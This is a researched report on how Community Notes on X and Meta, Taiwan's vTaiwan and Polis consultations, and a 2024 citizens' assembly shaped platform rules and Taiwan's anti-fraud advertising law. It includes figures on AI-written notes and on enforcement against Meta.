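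The largest AI writer belongs to the company itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that it produced 52% of displayed notes between 2 and 29 June 2026. The paper's authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, and they describe the process in detail:

1. Users ask for a note on a post, or ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. X sorts these posts into lists according to how much demand they attract.
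2. For all but the list with the highest demand, a model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and discards many of the others.
3. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft up to three notes each.
4. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, or whose sources don't support the correction.
5. Once the company's writer has submitted a note, another model watches the ratings. It can delete a note that looks likely to fail after as few as three of them.

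Human raters still decide which notes appear, and AI accounts cannot rate. X also limits how many notes an AI account may submit. The limit is 50 a day for an account whose helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of its recent total, and it rises to 500 a day if the margin is 20%.

The extra supply has increased the number of notes reaching helpful status each day, which Miller and colleagues report rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. The company's writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using only 22% of raters' work, which matters because many notes fail for lack of ratings. AI writers also reach posts that people leave alone. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had proposals only from AI writers and 30% only from humans.

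AI-written notes on politics may even gain agreement more easily than human ones. The R Street Institute found that 15.8% of AI-written political notes were displayed, compared with 5.7% of human ones. But the AI and human writers didn't cover the same posts, and AI writers can select posts where a note is likely to be displayed. This selection is a concern because a writer that aims for broad agreement will tend to skip posts where agreement is unlikely, including the divisive falsehoods that the scheme already handles badly.

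The company's software now also chooses the subject and wording of about half the corrections that people read. Indicator points out that X had promised to broaden the range of voices in fact-checking, and argues that power is passing to a tiny group of people who run bots. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, replied that the growing number of AI notes displayed shows that people value them. The company has also published the code for its AI note writer, which is subject to the same entry test and quotas as its competitors. But X designs that test and uses its own models to help assess the 50 notes that every new AI account must submit.

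In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, a newer feature that comes closer to deliberation. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises the text, deciding which suggestions to adopt. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the revisions generally made notes more helpful. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Collaborative notes attracted few raters, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. In about 5% of suggestions, contributors objected to any use of AI in the scheme.

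### Meta's and TikTok's versions

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with a notes scheme, which it launched on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that April. TikTok followed with Footnotes, which supplements its fact-checkers. Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm, according to de la Fuente and colleagues, but by late 2025 neither Meta nor TikTok had published the code it ran. Most research on such schemes is about X because X releases its code, notes and ratings.

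Outsiders have to judge Meta's version largely by the totals the company chooses to announce. According to a submission about the scheme by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, Meta disclosed in September 2025 that contributors had written 15,000 notes and that it had published 900 of them. A year later, Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, takes the 50,000 to be published notes, or about one for every 28 contributors, and argues that such totals are a poor measure of effectiveness. They don't show how many misleading posts went without a note, or how long the notes took to appear.

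In one outside check, notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*. A single site's list is a narrow benchmark, since volunteers may choose different posts to correct than professionals do.

In September 2026, Meta also announced the start of a Community Notes test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. During the test, the public cannot see the notes and professional fact-checking continues (Loupia, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, 2026). But Meta has suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end (Bell, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, 2026).

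Ending that work could also weaken the notes. On X, notes that cited a certified fact-checking organisation were displayed 12.7% of the time, compared with 8.1% for other notes, although only 3.2% of notes cited one. Stewart and colleagues point out that almost three-quarters of certified organisations received money from Meta. AI writers draw on the same material, and the R Street Institute lists Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among their common sources.

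### What the companies still control

Users have gained some power on X because their ratings determine which notes appear. Outsiders can check the results by running the published code, as Nudo and colleagues did. Most decisions about what people see on a platform cannot be checked this way. But users have no vote on the rules. The company chose the threshold, replaced majority rule, added separate models for different regions and allowed AI writers. Until 2024, X asked contributors how much harm a misleading post could do. Full Fact criticises X for dropping that question, because the scheme now treats all posts alike however dangerous they are.

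The platform also keeps most of its power under Community Notes. A note adds text beneath a post, but X's ranking still determines how many people see the post. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* states that the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, so contributors can correct only what Meta leaves up.

An owner can also replace a whole system of corrections at will. Meta set up an Oversight Board to review its content decisions but did not consult it before ending US fact-checking, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. In November 2025, Meta asked the board the narrower question of how to decide which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes abroad.

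The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) concludes that notes could support free expression if they had enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. It also warns of risks under repressive governments, around some elections and during conflicts. According to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, the board went beyond the question Meta had asked by doubting whether the design is suitable as a platform's main defence against misinformation.

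An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that such advice can be a meaningful check on platform power. It obliges Meta to hear objections in public, but the opinion is not binding. Contributors have even less formal influence than the board, since neither X nor Meta lets them block a change to the formula or the closure of the scheme.

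## vTaiwan and the Uber rules: mapping opinion with Polis

The best-known attempt to use deliberation technology to bind a company by law took place in Taiwan. In the summer of 2015, volunteers used the opinion-mapping program Polis to ask the public how the state should regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. New rules followed in 2016, but the dispute between Uber and the government continued for years.

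### From an occupied parliament to vTaiwan

In March 2014, Taiwan's government tried to push through a trade agreement with China. Students and activists feared it would give Beijing too much leverage over the economy and occupied parliament for about three weeks, in what became known as the Sunflower Movement. A network of civic-minded programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") helped them broadcast and document the protest. According to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, half a million people joined the largest demonstration. The occupation ended after the speaker of parliament accepted their demand for a review process before the agreement could pass.

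The government then looked for a better way to hear from young people. In December 2014, the minister Jaclyn Tsai attended a g0v hackathon and proposed a neutral platform where online communities could exchange policy ideas, as Tang recounts in *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*. Tang was then a g0v programmer and became digital minister in 2016. In response, g0v volunteers built vTaiwan (the "v" stands for "virtual"), a process that takes an issue through proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Polis collects the opinions, and people with a stake in the issue then discuss the results in person.

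### How Polis draws its map

A small team in Seattle began developing Polis in 2012. The program works in five steps, as its makers Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021):

1. The organisers post a question and usually a few opening statements.
2. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's.
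3. The software enters the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. If a person has not voted on a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements.
4. A technique called principal components analysis reduces the table to two dimensions, by finding the two directions in which people's votes vary most. On the resulting map, people who vote alike appear close together.
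5. The software divides the people on the map into groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated ones.

Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who have voted on few statements towards the centre of the map, where they look like moderates. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person has voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues concede that the correction is somewhat ad hoc.

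The software uses only the votes and never analyses the text, so it worked in Chinese without any changes.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis also scores how well each statement does across the groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement, and then it multiplies the estimates together:

group-informed consensus = product over all groups of (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

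*Group Informed Consensus*, part of the documentation from The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives the same formula. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator sets the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and stops a few early votes from producing extreme scores.

Suppose Polis has found one group of 100 people and another of 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

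| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees in the group of 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Agrees in the group of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Agrees among all 150 | 80% | 83% |
| Consensus score | 81/102 × 41/52 = 0.63 | 101/102 × 26/52 = 0.50 |

Statement Y would win a plain vote, but Statement X wins on consensus because it has solid support in both groups. Every group counts equally, however small. If all 100 people in one group agree with a statement and all ten in another disagree, the consensus score is only 101/102 × 1/12, or about 0.08.

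This protects minorities, but it makes the result depend on where the software draws the line between groups. Suppose the software had divided the same 150 people into two groups of 75, with each statement's supporters spread as evenly as possible between them. Statement Y would then score 0.68 and Statement X 0.63, reversing their order even though no one had changed a vote. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. The Community Notes formula doesn't depend on such a boundary, because it places raters on a continuous scale.

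### The Uber consultation of 2015

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013 as a technology company, but the government regarded it as a transport business operating without the proper registration. vTaiwan's organisers asked whether UberX, Uber's service using private drivers, should have to follow the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other interested groups to take part, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. Voting ran from 15 July to 14 August.

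Published participant counts differ widely. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, used the daily voting records and counted 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person. Small and colleagues give close to 2,000 participants. After moderators removed statements and the software left out people with too few votes, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000 participants, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* gives more than 4,500. The lower figures are more reliable because they come from people who analysed the data.

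The participants split into one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. Within a few days the opposing group was about twice as large, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). By the end, the group favouring Uber appeared to be larger, Moats and Tseng report.

Nearly all participants nevertheless agreed with seven statements, including calls for the government to regulate fairly, for private passenger vehicles to be registered, and for drivers to be free to join several fleets and platforms. Small and colleagues also found broad support for compulsory liability insurance. Even taxi drivers tended to agree that Uber's arrival was an opportunity to improve transport services.

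The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August 2015, which the organisers streamed live. By Tang's count, 1,875 people attended, including representatives of Uber, government ministries, Taipei's largest taxi company and a taxi drivers' association. Shareable reports what each side offered:

- Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to obtain professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its liability insurance with the transport minister.
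- The drivers' association was willing to work with Uber's taxi-booking service if the two could agree on terms.
- The taxi company promised better service in return for prices that could vary with demand.

On 23 May 2016, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. From July, taxis no longer had to be yellow, and "high-end" services that took bookings by app could operate if they did not undercut existing fares.

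### How the organisers and the software shaped the result

The organisers' role looks larger in the daily records than in MIT Technology Review's account, which describes hostile camps gradually finding common ground by writing statements the other side could support. Before voting opened, a moderator had entered ten statements, including one that proposed insurance for Uber drivers and another that proposed allowing taxi and Uber drivers to work for different companies. Versions of both ideas ended up among the points of agreement. The votes usefully showed that both sides supported these proposals, but the participants did not have to come up with them.

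The moderator also deleted and reworded statements during the vote. On the second day, several participants wrote that Uber was already breaking the law and the government should simply enforce it. The moderator deleted some of these statements, possibly because they were too long. A shorter version, which Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably wrote, eventually received more disagree votes than any other statement. Small and colleagues explain that moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements because Polis could not yet choose which to show first, so a long list would have wasted participants' time. They acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on well-meaning moderators.

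Moats and Tseng found four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two from the third day onwards. Statements praising Uber as better than taxis began to appear just after the split into two. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two opposing camps may have encouraged them to write statements supporting their own side, though they cannot establish which caused which. An opening question that invited a yes or no may also have encouraged a split. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group still liked Uber's prices and flexible jobs, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted the state to regulate it.

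Their reanalysis maps only agree votes, whereas Polis also counts disagrees, so it probably makes the public look less divided than it was. But figures from Small and colleagues also suggest that "for or against Uber" leaves out much of what people thought. That division accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, and the map's second dimension, which roughly reflected attitudes to regulation, for another 6.2%. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation. People cast about 27 votes each on 98 statements, so the software probably filled in more than half of the final table with averages.

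Organisers stopped recruiting once they had as many participants as a typical opinion poll, but that number didn't make the group representative. A random sample of 1,238 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. No such margin applies to people who answered an invitation or an advertisement. The relative size of the two camps changed during the month, which shows how much the balance depended on who had joined so far. Agreement across both camps is less sensitive to their size, though it still isn't evidence of what people who stayed away thought.

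The organisers also told participants not to respond to other people's statements, so they could not exchange reasons. RadicalxChange's *Taiwan Grassroots Digital Democracy That Works* defends this restriction as a way to reduce hate speech, abuse and trolling. But a vote doesn't show why someone agrees, or whether a good argument would change that person's mind, so the Polis vote only prepared for deliberation. The exchange of arguments came at the August meeting, where companies and associations made the commitments.

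### Uber's later dealings with the state

Uber did not join the category of app-based taxis that the 2016 rules had created. On 6 January 2017, an amended Highway Act raised the maximum fine for illegal taxi services to NT$25 million (about US$785,000) per incident, which AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Runs Out of Gas in Taiwan* (2017) calls the highest in the world. Uber's fines passed NT$1 billion, and it suspended its service on 10 February. In March, the authorities froze its local bank deposits over an unpaid tax bill.

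Uber resumed service that April after what it called "constructive talks" with the authorities (Toh, 2017, *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*). Under the new arrangement, it supplied its technology to car-rental companies, which provided the rides. It also agreed to pay taxes and insure passengers against injury, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019). Insurance had been a point of consensus in 2015, but Uber accepted this arrangement only after the state had made its old business unaffordable.

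That arrangement lasted about two years. In February 2019, the transport ministry concluded that Uber was effectively a taxi service and that its rental model was unfair to taxis. An amendment that June, soon known as the "Uber clause", required rental services to charge by the hour or day and return each car to the garage between trips. Uber expected its fares to quadruple. Many observers told AmCham Taiwan that the ruling party wanted taxi drivers' votes in the 2020 election. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry had excluded drivers, rental companies, consumers and platforms from its consultation. An analyst interviewed by AmCham Taiwan thought a multi-stakeholder process should settle the legal definitions, which was the kind of work g0v had designed vTaiwan to do.

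Taiwan News reported that Uber gave way in October 2019 and agreed to work with the taxi industry, including "multipurpose" taxis. These taxis take bookings by app and need not be yellow, so they resemble the category opened in 2016. By August 2019, just over 1,000 drivers had joined the scheme, compared with Uber's 10,000. On 1 December, the ministry began fining drivers who broke the new rules (Taipei Times, 2019), and Uber changed its operations the same day. According to its announcement, Uber kept the fixed price that passengers see before a trip, which it had considered essential and feared losing.

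The government is still revising the rules. By July 2026, Uber and its partner fleets operated in 19 counties and cities (Liu, 2026, *Uber expands ride-hailing reach across Taiwan as trips and local demand rise*). That October, the transport ministry proposed bringing ride-hailing platforms themselves under taxi regulation and giving them a year to obtain a licence (姜, 2026, *網路叫車平台最快11月底納管 業者1年內須取得營業執照*). The proposal would also let one taxi work with several dispatch companies, much as vTaiwan participants had recommended 11 years earlier.

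Uber objected to this part because it could make responsibility for a trip unclear. It also opposed controls on service fees, and asked the ministry to extend the 14-day comment period to 60 days (三立新聞網, *交通部突預告修法「管叫車」！一車多隊＋管服務費 Uber急喊：太倉促*). The amended platform rules nevertheless took effect on 19 November, according to 台灣大紀元's *叫車平台納管 1年內完成領照* (2026).

The consultation therefore plausibly influenced the 2016 rules, which followed its recommendations closely, though nobody can say what the ministry would have written without it. It took fines, frozen accounts and later amendments to bring Uber into line, and taxi companies pressed for tougher treatment throughout. Uber also depends on cars and drivers in Taiwan, and the state can fine those drivers. A social media platform like Facebook may be harder to discipline if it has few staff and little property in the country.

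### Did 80% of cases lead to government action?

Supporters often cite a success rate for vTaiwan's cases as a whole. According to MIT Technology Review, vTaiwan's website stated in August 2018 that organisers had used the process in 26 cases and that 80% had led to "decisive government action". Tang and Weyl's book gives the same percentage for 28 issues but calls the result "legislative action", a stronger claim. The book cites no source for the figure and does not list the cases.

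Three outcomes are easy to identify. Parliament passed a company law that participants had helped to draft, which Nesta lists among vTaiwan's achievements. The government adopted the ride-hailing rules, and a new act created a "sandbox" where financial firms could test new technology. Three of 26 cases would be about 12%, but that is a minimum because other consultations may have changed regulations or official practice without attracting much notice.

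The case of online alcohol sales might count as "government action" under a broad definition, but it did not change the law. In March 2016, about 450 people began working on the issue, which had been stuck for years. Within weeks they agreed to limit sales to a few platforms, accept only credit cards and have buyers collect their orders from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. The government put these ideas into a draft bill and sent it to parliament. After a new president took office that May, her administration withdrew all pending bills, including this one.

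The 80% figure is therefore best treated as the project's own count of cases in which officials responded in some way. vTaiwan's current organisers told People Powered, for *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, that they have no concrete figures on how many policies their work has directly shaped. The people who ran the process also produced much of the early evidence about it. For example, Tang co-wrote *vTaiwan* with Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, which presents the Uber consultation as a case study.

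### vTaiwan's decline and the Join platform

Officials had no duty to use vTaiwan or follow its recommendations. Jason Hsu, a former activist and legislator who had helped create it, called it "a tiger without teeth" in 2018. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said it had at times come "close to death". The government used it only for questions about the digital economy, reasoning that people interested in these would be comfortable online. The g0v co-founder C.L. Kao wanted to try it on pensions and labour law, and warned that if the government ignored its recommendations, vTaiwan would look like "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

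Hsu later said that the government had not used vTaiwan for any major decision since 2018. Noveck quotes this remark in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* as confirmation of what she had long feared. *Plurality* puts more emphasis on the pandemic, which interrupted in-person meetings, but also mentions volunteers' heavy workload, the narrow range of topics and the fact that officials did not have to respond. At its peak, vTaiwan had about 200,000 users, roughly 1% of the population. People Powered describes a project with five to seven active contributors, no direct government support and about 50 participants per event.

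The volunteers still influence policy occasionally. According to their programme coordinator, some feedback from their discussions reached the National Human Rights Commission's recommendations on a draft AI law. The volunteers now use LLMs to summarise opinions, and ask participants to check the summaries. At an event about fraud, they also tried using AI to remove offensive or emotional wording from people's statements. One statement contained a Chinese word that can mean either a driver or someone who withdraws cash for a fraud gang. The AI replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants.

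Defenders can point to Join, the platform the government built from the experience. Join is mainly a petition site but has sometimes used Polis. If a proposal attracts 5,000 supporters, the relevant agencies must discuss it and give a reasoned reply. In one early case, 6,100 people backed a petition to make menstrual cups easier to buy, and the authorities approved it in March 2017. Plurality reports that about half the population has used Join and that it averages 11,000 visitors a day.

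Join also covers subjects other than technology. In 2018, more than 10,000 people voted on a petition to punish drunk drivers and sex offenders by caning. Some supported caning, some opposed it, and a third group thought it too mild, but the proposals with the broadest support were for preventive measures, such as fitting cars with alcohol locks.

By June 2022, people had submitted 13,853 petitions, and only 289, about 2%, had reached the threshold of 5,000 supporters. Bertelsmann Stiftung praises the quality of the official replies but finds little in-depth discussion on the site. Officials must explain their decisions, but they can reject even a petition that far exceeds the threshold.

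## Taiwan's citizens' assembly on online information and the law on scam advertisements

In July 2024, Taiwan passed a law that makes large platforms check who pays for the advertisements they carry and take down suspected scams within 24 hours of an official notice. Less than four months earlier, the Ministry of Digital Affairs had brought 447 people together online for an afternoon to discuss what platforms should do about false and AI-generated content. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, presents the law as a result of that discussion. There is good evidence that the law changed how platforms behave, but much less evidence that the assembly influenced the law.

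### A Deliberative Poll with an automated moderator

The assembly took place on 23 March 2024. It followed Fishkin's method of Deliberative Polling, with one survey before the discussion and another after it. The theme was "information integrity", meaning that people can rely on what they find online to be accurate and trustworthy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four questions:

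- Is it better to strengthen large platforms' self-regulation or the government's supervision of them?
- How should platforms use AI to analyse new threats to information integrity?
- How should they use AI to help users maintain it?
- How should they use AI to raise standards?

None of these was specifically about scam advertisements.

The fullest record of the assembly is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. Officials sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers from 111, the government's official short number, and received 1,760 valid responses, just under 1%. They drew a stratified sample from these volunteers, choosing people by gender, age and place of residence in proportion to each group's share of the population. Analysts then corrected the remaining imbalance by giving more weight to survey answers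 from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones.

Stratifying a sample balances only the characteristics that the organisers choose. About 88% of participants had a college or graduate degree. The organisers wanted 53.6% to use a computer or the internet at work, in line with the national workforce, but 92.7% did. They also recruited some digital professionals directly instead of by lot, and 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people in digital work. These figures contradict Tang's later description of the participants as mirroring the population by education and occupation as well as by gender and residence.

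Seven academics advised on the briefing booklet, which set out arguments for and against each proposal. On the day, participants watched short videos and talked in groups of about ten. They also questioned a panel of eight experts, then answered the survey again.

Stanford's online platform moderated the groups instead of a human. It displayed the agenda, queued the speakers, limited how long each could talk and prompted those who had said little. It also discouraged inappropriate language and transcribed the conversation as it happened. This let 44 groups meet at the same time without 44 trained facilitators. Participants gave the platform 8.1 out of 10 for equal participation. They rated the group discussions 7.0, lower than the 8.0 they gave both the booklet and the session with experts.

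### Support for regulation before and after the discussion

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted a score of 6 or more as agreement. The "before" figures below were calculated by reversing the changes the ministry reported.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
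| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI should pay heavy fines | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| AI systems that break the standards should be suspended until reviewed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

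Most of these majorities existed before the participants deliberated, and they shrank slightly as a result of the discussion. An ordinary poll of the same people would have given the government much the same mandate for fines and labels.

The survey also didn't show whether participants preferred self-regulation or state supervision. Since 85.3% assigned the main responsibility to platforms and 86.2% assigned it to the government, at least 71.5% must have assigned it to both. According to the ministry's written summary, some participants wanted platforms to tighten their own rules in response to public feedback, while others wanted strict official standards backed by large fines.

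The discussion changed opinion most on whether platforms should disclose their algorithms, a demand that lost 27.5 percentage points of support. The ministry did not explain the drop. Participants may have come to think that disclosure would help scammers, or that it would be less useful to the public than they had assumed.

### Tang's account of how the law came about

In talks since then, Tang has described three ideas from the discussion groups. One group wanted platforms to label every advertisement "probably scam" unless the advertiser had signed it with a trusted digital signature, an electronic proof of identity that is hard to forge. Another proposed that if someone lost seven million dollars to an unsigned investment scam, the platform should owe the full amount. A third suggested slowing down connections to TikTok's videos if the company ignored the rules and refused to open an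 office in Taiwan. According to Tang, all three ideas survived a final vote, more than 85% of participants were happy with the package and the rest could live with it, so it became law.

The ministry's report mentions neither these three measures nor a vote on a package. Its figures of around 85% are for separate statements, such as those in the table. The ideas may still have come up in individual groups. Participants did ask how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and whether fines would exceed the profit from breaking the rules. Four days after the assembly, Tang told visiting researchers that participants favoured digital signatures for advertisers and more oversight of large platforms, according to archive.tw's *Conversation with Stanford graduate students* (2024).

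In April, Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, shows that Tang asked for clear marking of AI-generated answers and their sources, temporary suspension of accounts that persistently post deceptive content, and watermarks or similar labels on AI-generated media. The requests did not include liability for victims' losses. The companies mostly described labels and policies they already had or were planning.

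Several parts of the law also predated the assembly. Since 2023, securities law had required platforms to remove a fraudulent investment advertisement within 24 hours of a police notice. Chung and Chung, in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*, report fines of NT$120,000 for each violation, rising to NT$600,000 after the fifth. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*, Tang told an American delegation a few days before the assembly that Facebook was already liable for victims' losses to investment scams it had knowingly advertised. Tang also said that identity checks, which Facebook had applied to political advertisers since a 2019 agreement, would extend to all advertisers that year. The government had therefore already adopted a form of the second idea, liability, and planned a form of the first, identity checks.

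The exact date is unclear, but drafting almost certainly began before 23 March. In the conversation four days later, Tang explained which websites the draft's definition of an advertising platform left out, and had already discussed the signature requirement with Meta, Google and the messaging company LINE. Officials are unlikely to have done all that in four days. The Ministry of Justice's *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024) gives a different origin for the law, saying the ministry drafted the act and three related bills to carry out the government's existing anti-fraud programme. *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, an inquiry by Taiwan's official watchdog, the Control Yuan, likewise places the bills in a series of government plans and earlier amendments.

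Legislators were also pressing for action. According to the Taipei Times, an opposition member told Tang at a committee hearing in early March that fraud cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023, and that the ministry had failed to stop them. The cabinet approved the anti-fraud bills on 9 May, according to Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*. Parliament passed the main one on 12 July.

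The anti-fraud act took nearly four months, although Tang has summed up the sequence as "from broad listening to law in two months". An amendment to the electronic signatures law passed within two months of the assembly, but Tang had said in March that it was already before parliament and that all three parties backed it, disagreeing only about how quickly government bodies should have to comply.

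The assembly may have helped the act through parliament. Tang told the American delegation beforehand that the plan was to send the results to the responsible department as proof that people across the parties already wanted such a law, and to ask for it to pass quickly. No party had a majority, and Tang recalls that all three fast-tracked the bill. Evidence of broad public support could have made that easier, though rising fraud also gave every party a reason to vote for the bill. The ministry claims only, in its own report, that the opinions it collected "correspond" to the cabinet's draft. No evidence shows that the assembly led officials to add or change a clause. The platforms had more opportunities to influence the wording, because the Ministry of Digital Affairs consulted them several times while drafting the act and its detailed rules.

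### The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act

The act covers companies that sell advertising space on services where the public sees the advertisements. Under the Ministry of Digital Affairs' criteria (*一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準*), officials consider how likely fraudsters are to use a platform and whether its monthly visitors exceed 5% of the population, a little over a million people. They modelled these criteria on Britain's Online Safety Act. The first list of covered companies, in September 2024, named Google, Meta, LINE's parent company and TikTok.

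Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by a Taipei law firm, explains what these companies must do:

- A company with no office in Taiwan must appoint a legal representative there to receive documents and help it comply.
- It must verify the identity of whoever places an advertisement and whoever pays for it, and normally show both names to users.
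- If an advertisement uses AI to imitate a person, it must say so.
- Once the police or another authority reports a suspected scam, the platform has 24 hours to remove or block it. It must also suspend the advertiser's account and give investigators the identity details.
- Each year, it must publish how many advertisements it removed and how many accounts it suspended.

A platform that breaks the rules on suspected scams may become jointly liable for victims' losses. Victims can then claim the whole sum from the platform, which matters when the scammer is abroad or impossible to find. This is narrower than the idea in Tang's account, because a platform that complies with the act doesn't have to compensate victims of scams it missed.

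The identity rules are also looser than Tang had wanted. In March 2024, Tang spoke of making digital signatures mandatory because fraudsters could easily get round checks that relied on a photo of an identity document. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' final rules (*網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*) make a digital signature one of several options. An advertiser can instead send a copy of an identity document and confirm it with a one-time code or a matching bank account.

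Ordinary fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$345,000), and the ministry can repeat them until the company complies. For serious or persistent violations, it may impose higher fines, restrict the platform's traffic or block access to it. These stronger powers come closest to the proposal about TikTok.

The act protects platforms from claims by users or third parties for damage caused by complying with it. A company therefore risks a fine for leaving up a scam but little for removing an honest advertisement by mistake. Some assembly participants had raised a related concern about how the government would stay neutral and avoid suppressing free speech.

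In the law journal article *詐欺犯罪危害防制條例「類落地」條款之法制建構與前瞻*, 羅 calls the rules on legal representatives and blocking a milestone, because Taiwan had long relied on persuading platforms to behave better, but notes that Taiwan's laws against foreign disinformation have not advanced in the same way. The assembly discussed all kinds of false information, whereas the act deals with paid advertisements and leaves companies free to rank ordinary posts as they like.

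### Enforcement against Meta

Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes how Meta responded to the law, based on internal documents that Reuters obtained. After the 2023 law required checks on financial advertisers, Meta asked for more time, received it and still did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024, regulators told the company that it would have to verify all advertisers and would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would cost less than disobeying. The company hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline.

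Elsewhere, Meta's policy was to accept universal verification only where legislators required it. According to the documents, verification worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and Meta could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers. Meta's spokesperson denied that the company had tried to weaken regulation and described verification as one measure among many. In late 2025, a reporter tested Meta's defences by buying advertisements for a fake investment scheme. The reporter could not target Taiwan or Singapore, which both require verification, but could target the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil, according to the Taipei Times.

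Taiwan's regulators were slow to impose the penalties they had threatened. Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam advertisements in the first quarter of 2025, but by early May the ministry had not fined Meta. Taiwan News reported that the police complained of an "endless loop" in which they reported scams, Facebook removed them and the same ones came back. Meta received its first fine later that month, NT$1 million for two advertisements that did not disclose who had placed and paid for them. The Taipei Times reported that the minister told parliament there was no ground for further penalties because Meta had removed the other reported advertisements within 24 hours.

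Another fine, of NT$2.5 million, came after Taipei's city government reported 1,763 violations that summer. Most involved missing information about advertisers, which Meta then supplied. In 77 cases, Facebook missed the 24-hour deadline, partly because the city had sent its notices on paper, according to the Taipei Times.

In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta a total of about $590,000 for four violations, roughly five times the sum of these two fines. Before the new rules, Meta estimated that advertisements worth $342 million a year in Taiwan broke its own policies on false advertising or banned products. The 2025 fines came to less than 0.2% of that. Tang credits the fines with changing Facebook's behaviour, but Meta's documents suggest that the threat of a separate fine for every advertisement had already changed it.

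### How far scam advertising has fallen

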